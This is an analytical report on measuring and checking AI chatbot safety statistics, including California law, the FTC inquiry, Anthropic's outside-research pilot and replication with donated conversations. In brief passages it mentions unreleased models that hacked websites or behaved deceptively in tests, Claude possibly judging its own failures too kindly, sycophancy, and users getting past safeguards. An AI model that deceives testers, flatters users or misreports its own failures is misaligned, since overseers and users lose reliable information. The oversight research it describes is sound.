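All of these measures are voluntary, so a company can drop them when the results get worse. California has begun to require some reporting. Its *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. A chatbot doesn't need to be sold as a companion to qualify, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

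The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but operators don't have to start filing annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until 1 July 2027. In each report, an operator must state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing harmful replies about them. The office will post data from the reports online.

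A count of referrals doesn't measure prevalence and can easily mislead. Suppose two chatbots have the same number of users, the same share of those users need a referral, and each chatbot refers every person it detects only once. The chatbot that detects more of the people in need will have the higher count, even though the need is equally common among both groups of users.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
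|---|---|---|
| Users who express suicidal thoughts in a year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share the system detects | 80% | 20% |
| Referrals in the annual report | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| People missed | 20,000 | 80,000 |

Chatbot B looks safer in the report although it misses four times as many people. False alarms and repeated notices to one person would raise the count further. The law doesn't require companies to report their number of users, and it allows only the listed items in the report, so a company would have to publish that number elsewhere.

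Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but as the Daily Journal notes, the law doesn't specify which methods are suitable. An earlier version would have required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final text doesn't. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, though a user would probably struggle to prove that a poor report injured them.

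California has since added audits for chatbots that children use. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, which OpenAI supported (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Eichen and Leong explain that operators who admit children will have to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, publish a child safety policy, and undergo independent audits. Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. The new law amends a different section of the earlier one, so the annual reports are still required (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1119*).

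Auditors could see evidence that companies don't publish. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill, describes a version that required operators to consider data from actual use when assessing risks. Under that version, the state's attorney general would receive audit reports in confidence and publish an annual report from 2028, and researchers could apply for anonymised, aggregated audit data. Legislators have since amended the bill, so these details may have changed. According to CalMatters, the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, which is a stronger incentive to be accurate than a company has when it writes a blog post. But the auditors will check compliance with a law about children, so they may not examine a company's claims about adult users.

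### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

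The FTC's inquiry appears to cover public claims about safeguards. The agency can act against deceptive practices, including misleading users, and it has asked for both marketing materials and records of what the companies did. But the investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and neither of Curi's reports mentions usage studies. There is no public sign that the FTC is checking a figure such as OpenAI's 65%.

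A regulator could check a company's claims more easily than any outside researcher, because it can demand the starting rate, the number of conversations and any results the company left out. The possibility of such a check might make companies more careful about what they claim. It might also lead their lawyers to advise against publishing studies at all, which is an argument for requiring every large developer to report a few fixed figures.

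### A checklist for readers

- **Unit:** Write down what the percentage is a percentage of, which products and people it covers, and the dates. If any of these is missing, don't compare the figure with another one.
- **Arithmetic:** Try to recalculate the headline figure from the other published numbers.
- **Definition:** Think of two or three borderline conversations and work out whether they would count. If most would not, treat the figure as a count of the clearest cases.
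- **Errors:** Look for precision and recall on this particular label, not just on topics.
- **History:** Look for earlier results from the same classifier and definition, and ask who chose the starting date.
- **Improvement:** Find the starting rate, how the company picked the test conversations, and who graded the replies.
- **Missing results:** List everything the methods section says the researchers measured, and tick off the results. Then check whether measures from the company's last publication have disappeared.
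- **Bad news:** Ask what result would have embarrassed the company, and whether this study could have produced it.

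## Outside research on the developer's own data

Readers can apply that checklist only to results a company has chosen to publish. Outside researchers can go beyond those results if they can use the company's data to answer their own questions. Anthropic tried this with three outside groups in 2026, but its own staff ran the analyses and the groups did not see any conversations.

### How the pilot worked

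The groups were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. Work began in February 2026. Each group received a primer on what Clio can do and signed a collaboration agreement.

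The groups then proposed their studies and wrote their own facets. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped them put these questions into a form that Clio could run. The company also checked the proposals for legal risk, but it says it didn't steer them based on how the results might make it look. After a trial on WildChat, the groups could revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them.

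Anthropic ran the full studies on its own servers. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. All three samples date from April and May 2026 and cover only the Free, Pro and Max plans, so they leave out business customers and products that other companies build on Claude.

Staff then read every cluster description before passing it to the outside researchers. They kept most descriptions of misuse, but redacted or removed those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They told the researchers which clusters they had changed and why.

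| | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These figures cover only the open-ended clusters, and Oxford's figures leave out the question for which Anthropic withheld all results. In all of these figures, a cluster that lost one phrase counts the same as one that disappeared.

The redactions are small, but they cover the material that would be most useful to a study of safeguards. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish ways of evading its filters, but less reason to withhold them from a few researchers who have agreed to keep them confidential.

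The groups had about 60 days to analyse their results and write a first draft. Anthropic checked the drafts for accuracy and asked for some corrections to how they described Clio. In August 2026 it announced the pilot and released the exact outputs each group had received, so anyone can recalculate the results. Anthropic found the process slow and labour-intensive, and hasn't yet decided whether it can expand the programme.

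### Stanford's paper

Of the three papers, only Stanford's has been released. In early December 2026, Anthropic's announcement still listed the other two as unfinished.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, had Claude sort 249,834 conversations by how much would be at stake if the task went wrong. The lowest of four tiers, "ephemeral", covers private work that is easy to undo. The top tier, "high stakes", includes regulatory filings and contracts with legal liability. Of the conversations with a task to assess, 56% were in the top two tiers, "consequential" and "high stakes".

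The 56% is a share of only the conversations that had a task to assess. Because 34% of conversations had no such task, the share of all conversations is 56% × 66%, or about 37%, not over half as Anthropic's announcement says. Another result in the paper supports this reading. Claude separately identified high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of all conversations, which nearly matches the paper's 12% for the top tier if that is also a share of the 66% (12% × 66% = 7.9%).

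The paper has a similar problem. Its abstract reports active teaching in 67% of conversations, but that is a share of only the 175,000 conversations in which Claude judged that the user was trying to learn something. The 117,544 conversations with active teaching make up 47% of the whole sample.

"Consequential" is also a broad category. Claude's instructions give the example of an email to a client that needs careful wording, and one of the paper's worked examples from WildChat is a speech for a school politics course. Anthropic said in its summary that people bring high-stakes work to AI more than expected. Some do, since about 24% of the conversations about legal and financial guidance were in the top tier, but much of the 56% may be ordinary work that somebody else will read.

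The wording of a category may also explain part of the finding that people lead and Claude assists in 72% of conversations. The instructions define this category as one where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". If a man gives Claude his budget and dates and lets it plan his whole holiday, the conversation could qualify because Claude needed his input, even though Claude made nearly every decision.

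More important for safeguards, users substantially reworked Claude's output more often as the stakes rose from the lowest tier (46% of conversations) to the third (60%), but less often in the top tier (52%). The share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21% in the top tier. The paper's results section interprets this rise as users scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but its conclusion warns that the same change might weaken human oversight where it matters most. The two interpretations call for different responses from Anthropic, and the aggregate data can't show which is right. Finding out would require reading some of the conversations or asking the users what they did next.

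### How well Stanford could check its labels

Shao and colleagues couldn't test their labels on conversations with Claude. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with Claude Haiku 4.5's. The model was right 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the prompts until it got all ten right.

This is a sensible way to improve a prompt but a poor way to test it, because the researchers measured the final accuracy on the same conversations they had used to revise the prompt. Even if the model had labelled ten out of ten new conversations correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 70%.

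They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. For this they used normalised entropy:

H_norm = H / log K

H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread, and K is the number of possible answers. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. Task criticality scored 0.75. A low score would have suggested that the question didn't distinguish between conversations, but a high score isn't evidence of accuracy, because a model that picked labels at random would score close to 1.

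The paper's account of what Anthropic removed also differs from Anthropic's. According to the paper, Anthropic took out fewer than 5% of conversations, which "did not comply with their usage policies". Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described violations. Anthropic's account fits the numbers better. If it had deleted 4.28% of the conversations and left 249,834, it would have started with about 261,000, not the roughly 250,000 it reports. A cluster of users who pressed Claude to get past its refusals also remains in the results.

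A reader could therefore wrongly conclude that the paper covers only permitted uses. Anthropic's accuracy check was meant to include how the researchers described their data, but the discrepancy is still in the paper.

### The early results from Oxford and METR

The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Its early results are associations. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment also resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

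Claude labelled both sides of these conversations, which could create some of the association. If a friendly reply leads Claude to rate the assistant as warm and also to assume that the user is happy, the two ratings will rise together even if the user isn't. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Claude may be warm in response to a user who was already cheerful.

METR is estimating how much time Claude Code saves. It had already worked on this question with other data. In a note on coding agents from February, METR (2026) took its definition from Anthropic's research on productivity:

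time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

For that research, Anthropic had Claude estimate both times from 100,000 Claude.ai transcripts. METR's note also relied on an AI judge, which METR could check against only 34 known times.

In the pilot, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. This is encouraging, but as with Clio's ratings of how concerning conversations were, estimates can correlate highly with the true values and still be consistently too high or too low. If all of Claude's estimates were exactly double the known times, the correlation would be perfect, but every time saving would be twice what it should be.

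METR's comparison between models is less vulnerable to this. If Claude's estimates are twice the true values for both an old model and a new one, the ratio between their time savings is still correct. Anthropic chose dates before and after a model release so that METR could compare the two periods, and METR's preliminary finding is that newer models save considerably more time. But people may give a new model harder tasks, and Claude's estimates may be less accurate for those.

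### How independent the researchers were

The outside groups chose what to study, which was the most independent part of the pilot. Anthropic's influence on the wording of the questions was probably hard to avoid, since its staff knew how Clio behaves and the researchers didn't. The Stanford paper's lead author worked with them to refine the questions.

The groups had much less control over the analysis. Anthropic drew the samples, ran Clio, and decided which clusters to release. Outsiders could not confirm that a sample was random or that Anthropic had run the agreed prompts. There is no sign that anything went wrong at these steps, but the researchers had to trust the company, as readers of its own studies do.

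Anthropic could object to a draft on four grounds: user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise, the researchers were free under the agreements to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The four grounds are reasonable, although "accuracy" and "confidential information" could cover many objections in a serious dispute. The public descriptions of the agreements don't specify who would settle such a dispute.

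Anthropic paid for all the Clio runs and, where necessary, for the trials on WildChat. Stanford's work also had a grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Paying for computing is less of a concern than paying salaries, and few academic groups could run Clio any other way. Anthropic's control over future access is a bigger concern, because a researcher who hopes to return has a reason to soften any criticism of the company, even if the contract allows it to be harsh.

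The pilot still compares well with some other outside work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they can't check. Every agreement for outside research should include this right.

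### Which mistakes an outsider could catch

Nobody in the pilot tried to replicate a published finding about safeguards. Stanford studied how people work with Claude. METR's proposal resembled Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code, which concerned coding and expertise. Oxford's results on disagreement are related to sycophancy, but they don't show how often Claude gives in or whether newer models do so half as often. The pilot therefore provides no evidence for or against the figures Anthropic has used to justify its safeguards.

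A study of this kind could catch some important mistakes. If a company defined a problem narrowly to get a small number, or asked only questions with reassuring answers, outsiders could use a wider definition or ask other questions. The public release also makes it harder for anyone, including the outside researchers, to leave out an unwelcome result unnoticed. Readers can use the full Stanford paper to correct Anthropic's "over half" figure.

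Other mistakes would affect the outside study and the company's own work equally. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a harmful reply and Claude recognises only 60% of those conversations. If neither study had false alarms, both would report 0.6%, and their agreement would seem to confirm that figure. Both would also miss harm in conversations missing from both samples, and harm that occurs after the user closes the window.

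Stanford's results on friction show where this could matter. Claude found some difficulty or misunderstanding in 49.7% of conversations. Shao and colleagues attribute 38.6% of these cases to the model, 19.4% to the user and 42.0% to both. Claude was judging its own failures here, possibly too kindly. If a third of the shared cases were really Claude's fault alone, the model's share would rise to 52.6%. (The percentages are also cluster sizes, so they are rough.)

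Researchers can sometimes check labels against automatic records, which don't depend on a model's judgement. In its study of expertise in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its labels with logs of whether the code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes. There is no similar log for checking whether someone received good advice about a marriage.

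A proper check of the sycophancy findings would need a different grader and researchers who read some of the conversations themselves. Outside researchers could write their own definition of sycophancy and have Anthropic apply it to a fresh sample, using both Claude and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The open-weight model could run on Anthropic's servers, so no conversations would have to go to a competitor. The researchers would then label some conversations from users who had agreed to it, and see which model's labels were closer to their own.

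### Meta's election studies

A more ambitious collaboration ran into similar problems. In 2020, Meta agreed to let 17 outside academics work with its researchers on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Only Meta's staff handled the raw data, but the academics had the final say over the papers and took no pay from the company. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

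Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In "Independence by permission", which *Science* published alongside the papers, Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't consider the project a model for future work. The academics were independent because Meta allowed them to be. They also depended on its staff to tell them what data existed and how its systems worked, and the staff had little incentive to volunteer everything.

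A dispute over one of the experiments the following year showed why this matters. Researchers had replaced the usual ranking algorithm with a chronological feed for about three months. People with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which made the usual algorithm look good by comparison. The change had no detectable effect on political polarisation.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, in the middle of the experiment. They estimated that these changes cut the share of misinformation in people's feeds by at least 24%. For part of its run, the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, so its results may not apply to the algorithm in ordinary months.

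Meta had publicly announced emergency measures for the election in 2020, and the experiment was still a valid comparison of the two feeds during that period. But a reader of the paper could easily have thought the results applied to Facebook's normal algorithm.

The same thing could happen in a study of an AI assistant. If Anthropic changed Claude's system prompt or loosened a filter halfway through the sampling period, outside researchers might attribute the effect to users or to a new model. Developers could largely prevent this by giving researchers a dated list of changes to the model, system prompt and filters, and publishing it with the results.

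### Access under European law

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data from very large online platforms and search engines without depending on the company's willingness to share it. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

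The research must also help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or judge what companies do about them. The law's list of these risks includes serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users ought to qualify.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search feature, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks and pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

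OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, and Out-Law News in January 2027, so nobody could yet use these powers to study ChatGPT in early December 2026.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. For usage studies, an important question is how much of ChatGPT the designation covers in practice. The published user count covers search, but someone who confides in ChatGPT about suicide may never trigger a web search. If regulators read the designation narrowly, they could leave out the conversations that matter most for safeguards.

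Neither Claude nor the Gemini app has such a designation. The data-access rules may cover Google's AI Mode because it is part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. Researchers could therefore have legal access to data about one assistant but depend on its competitors to share theirs voluntarily.

Even for ChatGPT, OpenAI can ask the regulator to change a request for data that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, though it has to propose an alternative. European privacy law also applies. A request for thousands of full conversations would probably meet strong resistance, some of it justified.

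Researchers could learn a lot from a more modest request to OpenAI for the precision and recall of the classifier behind its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and for the rate of bad replies before its reported 65% reduction. These figures would not expose any conversations. It would also be useful to know if OpenAI had never measured the classifier's errors on live traffic.

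### Access through a court

Courts can compel far more disclosure than any research programme has offered. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other news organisations that are suing it for copyright infringement. They want the conversations partly to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles.

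OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. It also argued that a complete conversation reveals more about a person than a single question and answer. Judge Wang rejected the objections, relying on the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who can see the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

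The publishers had a fair reason to want the whole sample. If OpenAI chose the search terms, it could miss conversations that helped their case, and they would have no way to find out. Outside researchers have the same problem when a company runs the analysis for them.

But the privacy objection is also strong, because removing names doesn't reliably hide who wrote a long conversation. If one in 10,000 of these conversations still identified somebody (an invented figure), that would be 2,000 conversations. The users didn't agree to have their conversations shared, and most of them have no connection to the lawsuit. Restricting access to lawyers and experts lowers the risk, but sharing the data still creates another copy that someone could leak or steal.

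The order does little to help research on safeguards. The lawyers and experts can use the conversations only for the lawsuit, so they couldn't publish a count of any people in distress they came across. The sample also covers only December 2022 to November 2024, so it ends almost a year before OpenAI's October 2025 update.

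## Replicating findings with conversations collected elsewhere

Researchers who can't access a company's logs can ask users for their conversations. ChatGPT lets people export their whole history, and several universities have paid people to share theirs. These collections are far smaller than the company's own data, but the researchers choose the sample, the definitions and the classifier, and in most projects they can read the text.

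### Three kinds of check

Reproduction means reaching the same result from the same data. It can catch mistakes in arithmetic or labelling, but not a skewed sample. Replication means reaching the result from new data, which also tests whether the finding depended on who was in the sample. Researchers can also compare results from different methods, such as a log analysis and a set of test prompts. Agreement between methods is less exact but can be more convincing, because the methods are less likely to share faults.

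| Claim | Same data | New conversations | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic share | Checks the counting and labels | Works if donors resemble the company's users | Surveys, though people misremember |
| Rate of harmful replies | Lets a second grader judge the same replies | Works for common faults, fails for rare ones | Test prompts measure replies, not how often people need them |
| Effect of a safeguard | Checks the before-and-after comparison | Needs histories from both sides of the change | Test prompts sent to the old and new models |

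Outsiders can rarely attempt a full reproduction, because they would need the company's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a study from Cornell and Microsoft, analysed private conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and repeated the analysis on the public WildChat collection. The researchers released their code and labels for WildChat, so anyone can check those results, but outsiders have to trust the researchers on the Copilot results.

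### WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering people free access to ChatGPT's models if they agreed to share their conversations. The first release had a million conversations, and a later one has about 4.7 million. Because anyone can read them, WildChat has become the usual dataset for testing classifiers. OpenAI's economists and Anthropic's outside partners both used it for this purpose.

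WildChat is much less suitable for estimating how common something is. Its chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and datasets. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) guesses, as WildChat's creators do, that the users were more technical and more "online" than average, but nobody knows, because they were anonymous. Later months also contain huge numbers of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, which seem to come from software. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of these.

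In one comparison of WildChat and Copilot conversations, WildChat's users behaved most like the heaviest Copilot users. Some trends matched, such as simple factual lookups becoming less common, but others went in opposite directions. Requests for more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of Copilot conversations over six months of 2024, while in WildChat they fell from 22.7% to 11.3% over a longer period that began in 2023. A researcher with only WildChat could have reported the wrong trend for ordinary users.

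There are two more problems for safety research. People knew that strangers would read what they typed, which probably put off anyone who wanted to talk about suicide or an affair. Also, one widely used version of the data leaves out about 1.5 million conversations, nearly a third of the total, because a filter marked them as toxic. A study of harmful requests based on that version would miss many of the relevant cases.

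### Histories that users donate

Data donation avoids some of this, because people had the conversations before they knew a researcher would see them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories from 300 people using the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, although half of the donors lived in the United States. They donated about 138,000 conversations, and the average donor had been active for 714 days. In WildChat, by comparison, about 95% of users have a single conversation.

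Long chat histories show changes over time that a single week of logs can't. The share of conversations in which the donors followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to go next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Health conversations also became more common.

To get those long histories, Karnam and colleagues required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The median donor in the four-country study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had 60 conversations, so more than half of the donors in that study would not have qualified. Karnam and colleagues will also delete their data within three years of finishing the project, after which nobody can reproduce the results.

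A third project, *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), used both public and donated conversations to study people who treat a chatbot as an authority on personal questions, for instance by asking it to decide whether they should quit a job. The researchers used a classifier to distinguish such requests from requests for help in thinking a decision through. They applied it to about 69,000 public prompts, mostly from WildChat, and to 140,834 messages from 52 donors.

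In both WildChat and the donated data, requests to interpret a situation or another person grew as a share of personal questions, while requests for a range of options shrank. Requests for ChatGPT or Claude to make the decision rose clearly only among the donors. These results moderately support Anthropic's finding that conversations with potential for disempowerment became more common. Staff at a different company produced that finding, using a different definition and only conversations that users had rated. But the donors' trend is based on about 15 three-month periods and 52 people, all selected by the researchers because they used AI for personal matters, and it can't confirm any of Anthropic's rates.

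The donation tool showed each person an analysis of their own history and sent the researchers only the labels. This protects privacy well, but Cheng and colleagues, like analysts using Clio, could not read the conversations behind a surprising result. The donors could look at examples from their own chats, and 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate. Only 12 had correctly named their most frequent kind of request from memory beforehand, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys alone.

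### Who agrees to donate

People who hand over years of private conversations may well differ from those who refuse. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* reports that in an earlier study on Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay, 767 of the 2,884 people eligible to donate their ChatGPT histories did so (27%). When the researchers later asked those 767 for a second set of records, 425 agreed.

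The researchers compared the 425 with the 342 who dropped out at the second request and found almost no difference. Both groups had about one ChatGPT conversation every four days. This suggests that the second request didn't skew the sample much, but it doesn't show whether the 2,117 people who never donated were different, because nobody has seen their histories. Suppose 5% of the donors had discussed self-harm with ChatGPT, and 10% of the others had. The true rate among eligible people would be 8.7%, but nobody could tell that from the donated data.

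Some people drop out over privacy, and others will forget, since the export can take a day or more to arrive. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 932 people started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Donations also leave out people who have stopped using ChatGPT, people who reach AI through WhatsApp or a search engine, and probably any chats the donor had deleted.

Commercial panels are another possible source of conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used those of 2,626 Americans who were paid to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories with a data company. The dataset holds more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. Panels like this could let researchers apply the same definition to two companies' assistants, although only about 3,000 of this panel's 84,000 conversations about health and money were with Gemini. It is also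 unusual to join a panel that sells access to your chats, so self-selection remains a problem.

### The four-country study as a replication

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan comes closest to a replication of *How People Use ChatGPT*, though they didn't set out to test OpenAI's numbers. They used OpenAI's 24 topics, its definitions and its published prompt, with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, as the classifier.

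| Topic group | Chatterji and colleagues | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 28.8% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 21.5% |
| Technical help | about 5% | 8.5% |

Two of the four shares match closely. (The paper's own commentary describes the donors as slightly heavy on writing and light on technical help, the reverse of what these numbers show, so it may be comparing them with a different OpenAI release.)

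The differences may be due to when and where the conversations took place. Writing had fallen to 24% of ChatGPT messages by the end of OpenAI's study, and the donated histories continue into early 2026. India supplied 44% of the donated conversations, and OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) puts coding questions there at nearly three times the global median. A fairer test would compare the same months, using the topic shares OpenAI now publishes for July 2024 to September 2026 and the labels that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have released.

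The results for work use don't match. Only 18.5% of the Indian donors' conversations were about work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compare this with OpenAI's global figure of 27%, and attribute the gap to a young sample with many students. But OpenAI's figure for India is about 35% of messages, which makes the gap about twice as large. Age can't explain much of it, because OpenAI's Indian users are about as young as the donors. People aged 18 to 34 send roughly 80% of the messages in India, and 85% of the donors were between 18 and 35.

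Sampling could still explain part of the difference, because people who do small paid tasks online are less likely to have office jobs. One figure is also a share of conversations, while the other is a share of messages. If work conversations contained about 2.4 times as many messages as other conversations, 18.5% of conversations would be 35% of messages. The donation study also used Anthropic's prompt for this question, which has a separate category for coursework. About 20% of the Indian conversations fell into that category, and OpenAI's prompt may count some of them as work.

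The trends also differ. According to OpenAI, work was the main use of consumer ChatGPT in India until early 2025 and then fell steadily. Among the donors, the split between work and non-work use had been stable since mid-2024. Running the prompt OpenAI uses to classify messages as work on the donated messages would cost very little and would show how much of the difference comes from the classifier.

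The study therefore replicates the broad pattern of topics well, but not the figure for work in India. The methods differ too much to say which figure is closer to the truth. The study is also too small for most comparisons between groups. Of 21 differences by age or gender that looked real at first, only four remained after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Borrowing the companies' tools

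Using a company's classifier makes results comparable, but the replication also repeats the classifier's mistakes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked two of their classifiers against human labels and found that reliability varied by country. For the one that separates asking, doing and expressing, kappa was 0.72 in Brazil and 0.44 in Nigeria. They didn't check the topic classifier this way. Their appendix validates it by comparing its results with OpenAI's published shares and reviewing labels from a separate clustering method. The close match on practical guidance therefore can't be evidence both that the classifier works and that OpenAI's figure is right.

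The results on "expressing" show how two studies can share an error. Correcting the donors' share for false flags brought it close to OpenAI's global figure, but OpenAI's figure is apparently uncorrected, so it is fairer to compare raw numbers. In India, OpenAI classes about 25% of non-work use as expressing, which is about 16% of all use without counting any expressing at work. The donors' raw share is fairly close, at about a fifth. If OpenAI's classifier also raises two false flags for every real case, both figures are far too high, and they agree partly because they contain the same error.

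Outsiders can imitate Clio too, as Annamalai and colleagues did for their attack. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella wrote a similar pipeline that sorts each country's conversations into 500 small clusters and merges these into about 50 topics. It found uses that are hard to see in OpenAI's list. In Pakistan, the largest topic was translation between Urdu and English. In Brazil, self-reflection and emotional struggles made up 5.5% of conversations, while "relationships and personal reflection" made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages worldwide. The two categories are defined differently, but a company that planned its safeguards around the worldwide figure might underestimate the need in Brazil.

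The two researchers could read the conversations in a cluster, which Anthropic's staff could not. One of them read 100 "expressing" conversations from each country and found that nearly everyone who vented also asked for something, such as an explanation of what a newly prescribed medicine does. A safety test that treats emotional support and practical requests as separate situations would miss most of these conversations.

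### How many donors a rare harm needs

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. If people who donate their conversations resembled ChatGPT's users and were all active in a given week, the expected number of such people would be 1.5 per 1,000 donors.

| Donors | Expected cases in one week | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (*Bowling with ChatGPT*) | 0.45 | 64% |
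| 1,252 (four-country study) | 1.9 | 15% |
| 2,626 (commercial panel) | 3.9 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 15 | almost zero |

Even 15 cases would give only a rough estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be from 0.08% to 0.25%. That would be precise enough to detect a fivefold error in OpenAI's figure, but not a 1.5-fold error. One advantage of donated data is that researchers who can read the conversations could remove those a classifier flagged wrongly. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would add about ten false flags to the 15 real cases.

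Testing a safeguard's effect takes far more people. If OpenAI's 65% fall in bad replies was from 20% to 7%, researchers counting one reply per person would need about 110 affected people before the change and 110 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With 0.15% of users affected, that means more than 70,000 donors in each period. If the rate fell from 2% to 0.7%, they would need over 800,000 donors in each period.

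Long histories help less than one might hope. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged 102 weeks each, or about 30,600 weeks in total, and 0.15% of those weeks is about 46. These 46 cases would come from fewer than 46 people, because someone who is suicidal one week is much more likely to be suicidal the next. They would also be spread across three years and many models. OpenAI's update came on 3 October 2025 and the collection ended in January 2026, which leaves at most 17 weeks after the update, with fewer than eight expected cases. The seven weeks between the August model and the update would have about three.

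Long histories are better for studying common behaviour that changes within a person. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each donor's first three active months with their last three, and found that the share of "expressing" conversations rose for 81% of donors. Because these are the same people, an influx of new users can't be the cause. A company's report on one week of traffic can't separate changes in existing users from the arrival of new ones.

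### Recruiting the people affected

Researchers can get around the shortage of cases by looking for affected people directly. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, asked 766 donors (apparently the same group as the 767 on Prolific) to fill in the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. A quarter of the donors (195) scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate symptoms.

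In a subset of conversations weighted towards health, those 195 people sought support in 11.3% of their conversations, compared with 5.3% for everyone else. ChatGPT pointed them to professional help in 16.9% of their conversations about health or mental health, about the same as the 16.0% for other people. A developer analysing its logs could make this comparison only if it also gave users a questionnaire.

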